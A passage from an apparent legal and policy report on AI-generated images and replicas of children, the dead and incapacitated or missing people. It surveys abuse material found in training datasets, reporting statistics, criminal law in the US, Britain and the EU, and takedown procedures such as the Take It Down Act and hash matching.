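Legislators could give close relatives a temporary power to have replicas of a missing adult taken down, but not to license them. This power should end when she returns or objects. An abusive husband might misuse it, for example by having a video she made herself removed as a fake. The platform could check disputed requests with the police, who sometimes know that a missing woman is safe and can confirm it without revealing where she is.

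## Children, their parents and AI-generated images

The law lets parents decide for their child from birth, whereas a missing adult has no obvious proxy. Often, though, a parent or another relative published the pictures that others misuse. In 2023 and 2024, outsiders searched the training data of some of the first popular image generators and showed how far such pictures can spread.

### Children's pictures in training data

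In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, with their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes hundreds of known abuse images. LAION (2024) gives Thiel's total as 1,008 working links to abuse or likely abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day as Thiel's report, and complained that it had heard of the findings only a day earlier, from Bloomberg.

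The second finding concerned ordinary family photographs. In July, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 190 pictures of Australian children in the same dataset. One showed two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural, with a caption that gave their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. The researchers could not find this information anywhere else on the internet. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, children, parents and grandparents had posted the pictures that Human Rights Watch found on personal blogs and photo-sharing sites, often years before the dataset existed. A grandmother who put a birthday picture on her blog in 2012 could not have agreed to its use in an image generator, because image generators did not exist yet.

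LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations had given it lists of codes computed from known abuse images, so its staff could remove matching links without looking at the images. They removed 2,236 links, which LAION calls an upper limit on the known material because many were probably dead. They also removed the 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent, although they found that only some led to private information. By September, Human Rights Watch (2024) had found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children after reviewing less than 0.0001% of the dataset.

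The clean-up did not change models already trained on the old version. LAION disputed that such models could reproduce personal data. That is too confident, because image generators do memorise some of their training pictures. However, nobody has shown that a model can reproduce any of these children.

In 2025, Hong and colleagues audited a 0.1% sample of the later dataset CommonPool and found children's names, faces, birth certificates, passports and health details. The same year, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* described a search of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. Nearly 680 were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors, and more than 120 showed victims who had been identified or were already known to the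 centre. Anyone had been able to download the collection since 2019. The centre looked only for material it already had on file, so the true number may be higher.

Outsiders could make these searches because the datasets were public. Most commercial developers, including Amazon, do not publish theirs. In 2025 Amazon found suspected abuse material in its training data and reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as American online companies must. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, said she had little insight into where it came from. Unless Amazon discloses the sources, others cannot get the material removed from them.

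### What the counts of abuse images include

Amazon's reports also distorted the best-known statistic on the subject. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its reporting line received 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned possible abuse images in training data, which may not have been made by AI. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, blames the reporting form, on which companies ticked the same box for old images in training data, newly generated images, and text requests that produced nothing. As a result, people badly misjudged the scale of the problem for months.

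Of the remaining reports, more than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed such material, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it. NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played in another 133,000. Its staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, which is a better guide to the amount in circulation. The companies that reported them had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated. In 2024 and 2025 investigators identified more than 275 children as direct victims, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

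The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, uses a narrower measure, counting only images that its analysts have found online and judged illegal under British law. They counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. These figures cover still images; the analysts also found 3,443 videos in 2025, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). The totals depend partly on where analysts look, and they are not counts of the real children affected, because some of the children shown are invented and others appear in more than one image.

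Children's own reports come closer to that number. British under-18s can ask Report Remove, a helpline run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the counselling service Childline, to get sexual images of themselves taken down. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, against 397 in all of 2025. Analysts judged the images in 268 of the 420 reports to be illegal, but this did not confirm that the images were fake. The figures leave out children who are too ashamed to report the images or don't know about them.

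### Classmates

The people who make these images include other pupils. In autumn 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Fowler, who works for its research institute, reports that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery. Nearly one in five had made such images or knew someone who had. Nearly two-thirds of that group, or roughly one in eight of all respondents, said the images involved people they knew personally. The questions were not limited to school, and several teenagers may have been thinking of the same person.

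One in 17 young people surveyed by the child-safety group Thorn said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them (Education Week, 2025). Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* describes a British survey in which almost a quarter of secondary teachers said a pupil at their school had made a sexual image of a classmate, though several teachers at a large school could be reporting the same incident. Schools do not always respond well. A Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy whom she accused of making nude images of her and her friends (Common Sense Media, 2026).

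A parent's consent is nearly irrelevant when classmates make the images, because they have their own photographs of each other, but it matters more for pictures that schools publish. The IWF has described a case in which somebody copied pupils' photographs from a British secondary school's website, turned them into abuse images and sent them to the school. According to Schools Week's *Heads ask for more help on how to conquer misuse* (2026), 49% of 500 headteachers in one survey had dealt with the misuse of a pupil's image, including manipulation and blackmail, and fewer than half said their consent process covered AI deepfakes. The survey came from Aidos, a safeguarding platform that benefits if schools are worried. Even so, parents who agreed to prize-giving photographs had probably not considered that someone might use them to make deepfakes.

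### Real and invented children in criminal law

Supporters of all four views would ban sexual images of real children, whatever the parents say. Laws vary more when the child in the picture does not exist.

In the United States, the Supreme Court allowed bans on child pornography in 1982 because making it harms the child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors, since their production might involve no child. Congress responded in 2003 with two narrower rules. One covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from pictures of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, even if the child does not exist. Obscenity is a demanding test that requires, among other things, that a work lack serious value. Since 1969 the Court has also protected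 people's right to possess obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that protection to dismiss a charge of possessing wholly AI-generated obscene images, but let charges of making and distributing them proceed. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

A picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct has been illegal under federal child pornography law since the 1990s. Nude pictures that schoolboys make of classmates do not always meet that law's definition, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them in order to humiliate or harass the child.

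The 2002 decision rested on the assumption that nobody had to harm a child to make an image of an invented one. The LAION findings make that harder to say of a generator trained on pictures of real abuse. A defendant could answer that a couple of thousand links in 5.85 billion probably contributed nothing to his image, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise.

British law on indecent images of children applies even if the child shown does not exist. Since 1994, the statute on indecent photographs of children has also covered "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs. The statute applies if the person shown gives the impression of being a child. A 2009 law covers possession of drawings and other images that do not look like photographs. The new Crime and Policing Act adds offences aimed at image generators.

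The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise sexual "realistic images" of children, including children who do not exist. It lets them exempt people who make such images and keep them for private use, provided they used no real abuse material and there is no risk that the images will spread. The same act could therefore be a crime in one member state and legal in another. In March 2026, while legislators were negotiating a replacement, the Internet Watch Foundation asked them in *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) to criminalise the material in all its forms. In October the charity was still pressing the EU to act. The AI Act's ban on tools does not cover individuals acting privately.

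| Law | Sexual image altered from a real child's picture | Photorealistic image of an invented child |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | illegal if sexually explicit; other nude images illegal to publish in order to harass | illegal if indistinguishable from a real minor or obscene, with doubt about possession at home |
| Britain | illegal | illegal |
| EU directive | illegal | illegal, but member states may exempt private possession by the maker |

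### When the parent is the publisher

The agreement does not extend to lawful pictures. Suppose a mother posts a public video of her daughter's fifth birthday, and a toy company offers to pay for a replica of the girl based on it. People who treat likeness as property would let the mother license her daughter's likeness, as she might manage money left to the girl. Supporters of the dignity view would say the likeness is the girl's own and her mother can only look after it. Those who want narrow bans would see no reason to interfere with an advertisement that deceives nobody. A provider that refused by default would require someone, normally her mother, to opt in on the girl's behalf.

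Britain's National Crime Agency and the IWF warned parents in July 2026 that criminals can misuse everyday photographs. They advise keeping pictures of children off social media or sharing them only in private groups, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). This would keep the pictures from crawlers and most strangers, but it would do much less to prevent misuse by relatives, family friends and classmates, who are in the private group.

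Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of her data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if her country has set a lower age. Below that age, a parent has to consent. The rule covers services offered directly to the child, such as her own social media account, and does not determine whether her mother may post a video of her birthday. The American federal law on children's online privacy likewise covers information that companies collect from children under 13. The regulator that enforces it has said that companies need separate parental permission before disclosing such information to train AI, but a video that the mother uploads is not information collected from the child.

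American state laws have another gap. Hong and colleagues explain that Oregon requires a parent's consent before a business processes the data of a child under 13, but exempts lawfully public information, which a developer could argue covers most of the open web. Part of the exemption depends on whether the person the information describes made it public. A five-year-old did not post her own birthday video, so the argument should fail for her, but a dataset maker who collects billions of links has no way of knowing who posted each item.

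The GDPR exempts purely personal and family activities, but publishing to the whole internet generally is not exempt. In 2020, after a mother sued, a Dutch court ordered her children's grandmother to remove photographs of them from Facebook and Pinterest because the mother had not agreed to their publication. If the mother had posted the photographs herself, the children would have needed someone else to complain on their behalf.

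A French law of February 2024 requires parents to protect their child's image jointly and to involve the child in decisions according to age and maturity. A judge can forbid one parent from publishing pictures without the other's agreement and, if publication seriously harms the child's dignity, can give someone else control of the child's image.

### Family videos and licences

Parents who earn money from videos of their children have a stronger reason to ignore objections. Since July 2024, Illinois has required them to put part of the earnings in trust for a child under 16 who appears in at least 30% of their paid videos over a month. California and other states have passed similar laws. In 2025 Minnesota went further, barring children under 14 from appearing in paid videos and letting a child of 13 or over, or an adult who was filmed as a child, demand that whoever posted the videos delete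 them. Since 2020, French law has covered commercial videos of children under 16, and the child can ask a platform to erase them without a parent's permission.

Legislators wrote these laws for filming, but a family can now use an AI replica of a child instead, so her tiredness or refusal no longer limits what they can make. The Illinois threshold probably still applies, because it depends on how often the child's name, photograph or likeness appears. Limits on a child's working hours would not help, because she would not be working.

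The American NO FAKES bill has specific rules for digital replicas of children. A licence to replicate a living person under 18 can last at most five years and ends when the person turns 18. Unlike an adult's licence, it also needs a court's approval under state law. If the mother of a five-year-old girl licensed her daughter's likeness to a toy company, the licence could last only until the girl was ten. The mother could sign another then and a third when the girl was 15, but a court would have to approve each one, and the third could last only three years.

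This is the strongest protection for children in any of the American proposals discussed here, but it has three weaknesses. An authorised representative can sign for the child without asking her. Unless state law requires someone to represent the child separately, the judge hears only from a parent and a company who both want approval. And replicas may outlast the licence, as they may for adults, so an advertisement with the five-year-old's face might still be running when she is 30.

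As introduced in May 2026, the U.S. Senate bill also applied its exception for union agreements to minors. A child actor would then depend on whatever her union had negotiated, rather than on the judge and the time limit that would protect the girl in the toy advertisement.

### A child who disagrees

In 1975 Brooke Shields's mother signed unrestricted consents for a photographer's pictures of her daughter, who was ten. Shields, by then a famous teenage actress, later tried to stop him from using the pictures. New York's highest court ruled against her in *Shields v. Gross* (1983). The state's privacy statute accepted a parent's written consent, and the court held that a child could not cancel it later.

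English judges have been more willing to overrule a parent. In *Re Z* (1995), a mother wanted her daughter to take part in a television programme about the girl's special education. The Court of Appeal upheld an order preventing it because publicising the girl's treatment would not serve her welfare. Once a child is mature enough to understand what publication means, often at about 14, German law generally requires the child's consent as well as the parents'.

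Suppose the girl in the birthday video is now 15 and hates it. Her mother won't take it down, and the toy company's replica is still in an advertisement.

| Law | What she can do at 15 |
|---|---|
| GDPR | ask the platform and the company to erase her data, though her mother may invoke freedom of expression for the video |
| France, commercial family videos | ask for erasure without her parents |
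| Minnesota, paid family videos | demand deletion from whoever posted them |
| California's 2015 "eraser" law | nothing, as it covers only what she posted herself |
| New York, if her mother signed a consent | probably nothing |
| NO FAKES bill, if enacted | wait for the licence to end, while existing replicas may continue |

The GDPR suits her better than the American laws do, because it lets people act on regret. Its preamble mentions people who consented as children without understanding the risks. The EU's data-protection authorities also consider that a child who reaches the age of digital consent can withdraw the consent her parents gave. But erasing the video from a platform does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

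There is a good case for giving a child's refusal more weight than her agreement, as with adults who lack capacity, because she can reverse a refusal later but cannot withdraw a replica once it is published. The main objection is that young children also refuse vaccinations and baths, and parents rightly overrule them. This objection is weak for a toy advertisement, which the child does not need to appear in, but stronger where the family depends on the money.

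Some teenagers want a replica that their parents oppose. A parent's veto makes a 16-year-old wait two years at most, which seems fair because creating a replica is hard to undo.

### Replicas of dead children

In 2020 a South Korean television documentary showed Jang Ji-sung using a virtual-reality headset to meet a replica of her daughter Nayeon, who had died at seven. In August 2025 the American journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, whom a gunman had killed at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, when he was 17. Oliver's parents had made the avatar to campaign for gun control, and many viewers found the interview distasteful. Earlier that year Megan Garcia discovered chatbots on Character.AI that imitated her son Sewell Setzer without her consent. He had taken his own life at 14 after long use of the same service.

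None of the three children had agreed either. Garcia's case differs from the others because strangers made the replicas, and people who favour heirs' ownership would treat it differently for that reason alone. Under a strict consent rule, all three replicas were wrong. Most people would probably also distinguish between Nayeon's replica, which played with her mother, and Oliver's, which gave political opinions to an audience. Oliver was old enough to have had political opinions, and his parents may well have known them. But a 17-year-old's views can differ sharply from his parents', and viewers of the interview could not tell whose they were hearing. A child of seven has no such views to misrepresent, so the case for letting the parents decide is stronger, particularly when the replica is used only at home.

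When a child dies, the NO FAKES bill would give most decisions about replicas of her to her parents, who usually inherit from her. It would also end her special protection, because the rules on court approval and the five-year limit on licenses apply to "a living individual" under 18. A toy company that needed a judge's approval to replicate a five-year-old would need only her parents' signature if she died, and they could sell the company the right outright. Congress could fix this by requiring court approval for replicas of anyone who died under 18, at least until the date she would have turned 18.

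If separated parents inherit equally and disagree, the bill as introduced does not specify whether one of them can license their child's replica alone. A father who barely knew his daughter might have as much say as the mother who raised her, although some states disinherit parents who abandoned a child. Brothers and sisters would have no say, though they may have to watch a replica of a child they grew up with.

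### Whether parental consent protects children

In a study published in 2017, Carol Moser and colleagues surveyed 331 pairs of parents and children. The pairs largely agreed about how much the parents shared online, but the children thought parents should ask permission more often than the parents thought necessary. The study predates realistic image generators and did not test whether asking permission prevents harm.

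The most useful evidence would show where misused pictures come from. NCMEC, the IWF and the police could record, for each identified child, whether the original came from a parent's public account, a school website, the child's own account or a classmate's phone. Parental consent would be a large part of the problem if most came from parents' public accounts. If most came from classmates' phones, rules about parental consent would protect few children from sexual deepfakes, and the effort should go into schools and the tools that generate the images.

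For lawful uses, researchers could show parents pictures and proposed replicas of their child and ask which they would allow, then ask the child the same questions separately, and again when she turns 18. Frequent reversals at 18 would support a right to cancel. Researchers could also use Minnesota as a natural experiment, counting how many people use its deletion right and how old they are, and comparing the number of family channels there with the number in neighbouring states without such a right. Courts that approve children's entertainment contracts could publish how often they refuse one. If courts almost never refuse, the approval that the NO FAKES bill requires would be a formality.

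## Whether removal on request protects people who cannot make the request

A parent, guardian or heir who finds a replica online usually starts by asking the website to take it down. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and Britain also rely on such requests, through procedures known as notice and removal. How well these procedures protect people who cannot make a request therefore depends largely on who may make one for them.

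### What the Take It Down Act requires

The main American law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Its criminal provisions forbid knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. AI-made images count as "digital forgeries" if a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor.

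The Act's removal rules have applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. They cover websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. They exclude email, internet providers, and sites that mostly choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section. The Act defines "intimate" as showing nudity or sexual conduct, so it does not cover the sleeping-pill advertisement, the TikTok videos of missing children or the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente.

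A removal request must be in writing and contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual;
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". In its guidance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, says that people need not report each duplicate and that platforms should consider how to let people without an account send a request. The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), finds it unclear what "reasonable efforts" means. A platform could also argue that a cropped copy is not identical.

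A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Only the FTC can seek it, because the Act gives the person shown no right to sue the platform.

### Who may sign for someone else

The Act lets "an authorized person acting on behalf of" the individual make the request, but it does not define "authorized" or mention people who are dead, incapacitated or missing.

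Orrick gives a parent or guardian as the example of an authorised person for a child. A court-appointed guardian can very probably sign for an adult who lacks capacity. It is less clear that a daughter who looks after her mother without a legal appointment can sign for her. It is not obvious that anyone can sign for a missing adult, unless he gave someone a suitable power before he disappeared.

There are three reasons to think that relatives cannot sign a removal request for someone who has died. An agent's authority normally ends when the person who gave it dies. The request must also state what the person shown believes, and a dead person has no beliefs to state. Finally, Congress took its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that expressly lets relatives act for the dead, but left out that permission.

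However, nothing in the Act limits "individual" to the living, and a dead woman has not consented to a fake made after her death. A court could accept either reading, though the text favours the narrower one, which covers only living people.

A platform may still remove the image, and the Act protects it from liability for doing so in good faith when it is apparent that the image was published unlawfully. A daughter who reports a nude fake of her dead mother will therefore often get it removed. But if the platform refuses, the FTC would struggle to show that the platform broke the law.

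Platforms' own forms vary. Bluesky accepts requests from people authorised to act for the person shown (*Reporting NCII*). Flickr asks for a copy of the requester's government ID so that its staff can match the name and photograph to the image. The daughter's ID would not match, so she would have to find her mother's and explain why she is sending it.

A family that gets no answer from a platform can report it to the FTC on a dedicated website. The FTC invites reports from people who appear in an image, from parents whose child does, and from anyone acting with the pictured person's permission. This covers the father of a murdered girl if "your child" includes a child who has died, but it covers a dead woman's daughter only if her mother gave permission while alive.

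### Enforcement since May 2026

On the day the removal rules took effect, the FTC (2026) opened the website for complaints. Its chairman had already written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC noted that the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the Act, according to Orrick.

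By early December the FTC does not appear to have taken any platform to court under the Act or published the number of complaints it has received. In late September it was still explaining how to file complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Its most closely related court case, from October, concerned Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail over intimate images. The FTC accuses the firm of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court has temporarily halted its activities. The case gives families reason to be careful about paying someone to remove a fake.

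Six months without a case is weak evidence that the law is failing, since investigations often take longer and many platforms may be complying. Outsiders would need complaint figures to judge whether the law is working.

### The right to sue under the DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 13 January 2026, is more explicit about people who cannot act for themselves. It would extend the 2022 statute, which lets people sue over real intimate images, to AI forgeries. For a person who is "under 18 years of age, incompetent, incapacitated, or deceased", the right to sue could pass to a guardian, a representative of the estate, "another family member, or any other person appointed as suitable by the court". Most of this wording is already in the 2022 statute, as published on FindLaw. That statute also bars the defendant from taking this role, which matters when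 the abuser is a relative.

The bill would also change the definition of consent to require that it be "competent" as well as conscious and voluntary. The Take It Down Act's definition does not include the word "competent." Under the bill, a man could not defend himself by pointing out that a woman with advanced dementia had nodded when he asked her.

A plaintiff could sue people who made the forgery, in some circumstances even if they never shared it, and people who shared it or knowingly asked for and received it. Labeling it as fake would not excuse them. If she won, she could choose either her actual losses plus the defendant's profits or a fixed $150,000, which would rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. A judge could also order the defendant to delete the forgery.

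The bill leaves two questions about the dead open. The first is whether it covers people who died before the forgery was made. The relative "assumes" the person's own rights, so a defendant could argue that someone already dead had no rights to pass on. On that reading, "deceased" covers only victims who were alive when the forgery was made but died before they could sue. The second question is when the time limit starts. It runs for ten years from the day the person discovers the forgery or turns 18, whichever is later, but someone already dead cannot discover a forgery. A judge would presumably count from the day the person's representative found it.

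Missing adults are not on the list. The bill would also do little against platforms, because a federal law known as Section 230 generally shields them from lawsuits over what users post. The family therefore has to identify the user, but according to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to find out who made the content.

The House had not voted on the bill by early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Paris Hilton, whose ex-boyfriend sold a sex tape of her two decades ago, went to the Capitol in November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House breaks in December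 without voting. They already had to do so after the Senate passed a version in the previous Congress.

### Notices under the NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would cover realistic replicas, sexual or not, and dead people's heirs would clearly have the right to complain. A notice would have to identify the person imitated and the replica, and state a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised and that none of the exclusions, such as the one for satire, applied. Anyone signing for the right holder would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had the authority to do so. The platform would have to act as soon as was "technologically and practically feasible", with no limit in hours.

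The Take It Down Act requires platforms to look for known identical copies after a request, but the FTC only encourages them to stop the image from reappearing. The U.S. Senate text of the bill would instead require platforms to remove later matching uploads but not to search for copies already there, so the daughter would have to find and report each existing copy.

The bill would also help her find out who uploaded the video. With a copy of her notice and a sworn statement of her purpose, she could get a court clerk to issue a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader, without a judge first considering whether the video was lawful. This would help a bereaved family act against someone who is tormenting them, but it could also expose an anonymous satirist.

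The user could object through the notarised procedure that critics of the bill dislike. The platform could still decline to restore the video, and it would have to keep the video down if the family sued during the waiting period.

### Removal duties in Europe and Britain

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone may report illegal content. The notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and email address. The platform must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, but the DSA sets no general deadline. The platform must give the uploader reasons for a removal, and either side can challenge the decision free of charge for at least six months. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

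This openness helps people without relatives, but the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and to each country's law. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only where publication is likely to cause "serious harm to that person", which is hard to show for someone who has died. German law is more useful. Besides giving relatives a say over a dead person's picture for ten years, it makes defaming the memory of the dead a crime, so a nude fake of the schoolteacher would probably be illegal there.

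For living people, EU law sometimes requires action before anyone complains. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had used a Romanian online marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the marketplace's operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has her explicit consent. That duty also protects people who cannot request removal, such as a woman with dementia or a missing man. It does not protect the dead, because it rests on the GDPR.

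Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Services must accept reports from users and from "affected persons" who do not use the service. These include the person shown, the parent of a child shown, and an adult who helps another adult who needs assistance to use the service. A carer of someone with a learning disability could qualify as the last of these. The American Act is less specific about carers. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a report.

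The British list of affected persons leaves out the relatives of dead and missing adults. A daughter with an account can report a fake intimate image of her dead mother as an ordinary user. But sharing the image is an offence only if the person shown did not consent, and it is doubtful whether the law counts a dead woman as such a person. If sharing it is not an offence, the platform has no duty to remove it on that ground.

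### Finding copies without storing the picture

Two free services try to stop an image from spreading across platforms. NCMEC runs Take It Down, which shares its name with the Act and covers sexual images of people under 18. The British Revenge Porn Helpline runs StopNCII, which covers adults.

A user selects the image on her own device, where software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file. The service sends the hash, not the image, to participating platforms, which compare it with the hashes of pictures that users upload (FTC).

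StopNCII matches photographs using PDQ, a method Facebook released in 2019. The software turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 64 by 64 points, and summarises its pattern of light and dark in 256 numbers. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the others become 0, giving a 256-bit code. To compare two pictures, a platform counts the bits that differ between their codes and commonly treats 31 or fewer as a match. Resizing or compressing a photograph changes few bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, so accidental matches are rare.

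The code describes a pattern of light and dark and contains nothing about who is in the picture. If a forger generates another nude image of the same woman in a different pose, its code will differ from the old one in far more than 31 bits, and the platform will not match the two. Heavy cropping can also defeat the match. A video is even easier to disguise if the service uses an exact hash, because re-saving the file changes the whole code.

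Hash matching works well when many people share the same image, but badly when a user can generate a new one in seconds. It also requires the family to have a copy of the image, and they may only have heard about it.

Parents and trusted adults can submit images to Take It Down for a young person, and adults can submit pictures of themselves from before they turned 18. StopNCII, by contrast, requires the person in the image to open the case, so a guardian cannot open one for a woman with dementia, nor can a widower for his late wife. This rule keeps an abusive partner from posing as a helper, but it also excludes people who cannot open a case themselves.

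### An experiment on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), by Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested how X handles removal requests. The researchers generated nude images of invented women, posted 50 of them on X, and reported half as copyright infringements and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

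Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. The most likely explanation is legal, since a platform that ignored a valid copyright notice risked losing its protection from lawsuits, while no federal law at the time punished it for ignoring a report about nudity. The study covered one platform and a small number of images, and its reports could not describe a real person's distress. It also predates the Take It Down Act, which was meant to change this behaviour. Repeating the experiment now would test the Act better than warning letters would. Researchers could add reports from senders who say they are the daughter of a dead woman or the guardian of a woman in a care home, and count how many platforms ask for proof, refuse or never answer.

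The result also suggests that families could use copyright, an option they may overlook. If a forger altered a selfie the schoolteacher took, her daughter probably inherited the copyright and can send a notice that platforms take seriously. But the claim is weak against a wholly new image, and the photographer or their employer owns the rights to a school's staff photograph.

### One fake of the schoolteacher

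Suppose that in October 2026 an anonymous user turns the teacher's staff photograph into a realistic nude and posts it on a social network. Her daughter learns of it eleven days later from a former pupil.

| Route | Can the daughter use it? | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own rules | usually, since many let any user report a fake nude | if the moderator rejects the report |
| Take It Down Act | perhaps not as of right, though the platform may accept her request | if the platform refuses, the FTC may have no case |
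| StopNCII | no | at the first step |
| Copyright notice | only if she owns the rights in the photograph | with a wholly new image |
| 2022 right to sue | doubtful, as Congress wrote it for real images | before a lawsuit |
| DEFIANCE Act, if enacted | yes by its wording, unless it excludes people who were already dead | if nobody can identify the user |
| NO FAKES bill, if enacted | yes, until June 2036 | with altered copies and foreign sites that ignore the notice |
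| EU's DSA | yes, and so can the pupil | where national law does not protect the dead |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | yes, as a user | if the offence does not cover the dead |

The daughter would probably get this picture removed, most likely through the platform's own rules. But the user could generate another the next day, and she would have to request removal again. If he instead posts a video of the teacher insulting her pupils, the Take It Down Act, StopNCII and the DEFIANCE Act would not cover it, because the video is not sexual.

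If the teacher left no relatives, the pupil could still report the picture under the platform's rules or, in Europe, as illegal content. But she never authorized him to act for her under the American Act, and he has no right to sue. Her friends also cannot report a picture they never see because it circulates in a private group.

### Removal of lawful images

The loose rules on who can sign a request help relatives, but they also help people who want lawful material removed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to verify the claim or the claimant's identity. It also has no process for the uploader to object or for the platform to restore the material. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls nonconsensual intimate imagery "a serious and gendered harm" but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

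Platforms have a financial incentive to remove images even when a request is probably invalid. If a platform thinks a request has a one-in-ten chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $5,300, assuming the FTC always acts and obtains the maximum. Removing the image costs almost nothing. Unlike the NO FAKES bill, the removal part has no penalty for false requests.

The removal part also lacks the criminal part's exception for images that are a matter of public concern. The photographs of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib showed the world how American soldiers had treated detainees, and none of the prisoners consented to their publication. If one of them, or a relative claiming to act for him, asked a platform to remove a picture, the removal rules would not require the platform to weigh the picture's historical importance.

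Giving uploaders a right to object to a removal would help. The NO FAKES procedure requires a notary and disclosure of a home address, but this one need not. The platform could keep the image offline during the review, since taking down a lawful picture for a few days usually does less damage than leaving up a fake nude for that long.

### Others who could make the request

The smallest useful reform would copy the 2022 statute's list of representatives into the Take It Down Act, add the relatives of missing people, and state that the Act covers images made after the death of the person shown. Relatives could then insist on removal without showing that anyone had authorised them. Disagreements among them matter less for removal than for permission, since few families will include someone who wants a fake nude of a relative to stay online. Families do fight over ordinary replicas, so a removal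 law that also covered those would need a rule for disputes.

Letting relatives request removal does not help people who have no relatives or whose relatives are the abusers. The DSA partly addresses this through trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators approve for their expertise and independence. Platforms must prioritise their notices, and a flagger that sends too many poor ones can lose its status. Experienced intermediaries seem to be effective. The Revenge Porn Helpline says it gets about 90% of the images it reports taken down, and many of the rest are on foreign sites that don't cooperate. That figure is not directly comparable with the Michigan experiment, because the helpline deals with many sites and follows up repeatedly.

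A trusted flagger still has to learn that an image exists, and most specialise in a type of content rather than a group of people. A public representative could instead act for particular groups. Spain already lets prosecutors act for dead children, and other countries could let a public guardian's office send notices for adults in care, missing people and dead people with no one to act for them. Care homes and police forces could report images they find to the office. It could also run reverse image searches for misuse of the faces of people it already represents, which is practical for a few thousand adults under guardianship but not for everyone who has died.

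## Whether technical safeguards can protect people who never registered their faces

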